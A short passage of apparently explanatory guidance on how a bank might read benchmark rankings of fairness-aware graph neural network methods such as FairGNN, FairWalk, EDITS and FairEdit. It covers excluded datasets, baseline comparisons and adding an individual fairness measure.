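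The average leaves out both Pokec datasets, where FairGNN had the smallest utility gap, only because EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on them. A bank that isn't considering those two methods should put the Pokec results back and rank the remaining methods again. It should also check the baseline, because FairWalk's average looks better than FairGNN's even though its AUC on Recidivism was 72, compared with 87 for its baseline, plain DeepWalk, and 93 for FairGNN.

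None of these ranks includes an individual fairness measure, so a bank that also wants similar applicants to get similar results would have to compute one itself for the two or three methods it is still considering. It could use its past applications and its own similarity measure, train each method several times, and compare the scores directly rather than by rank.
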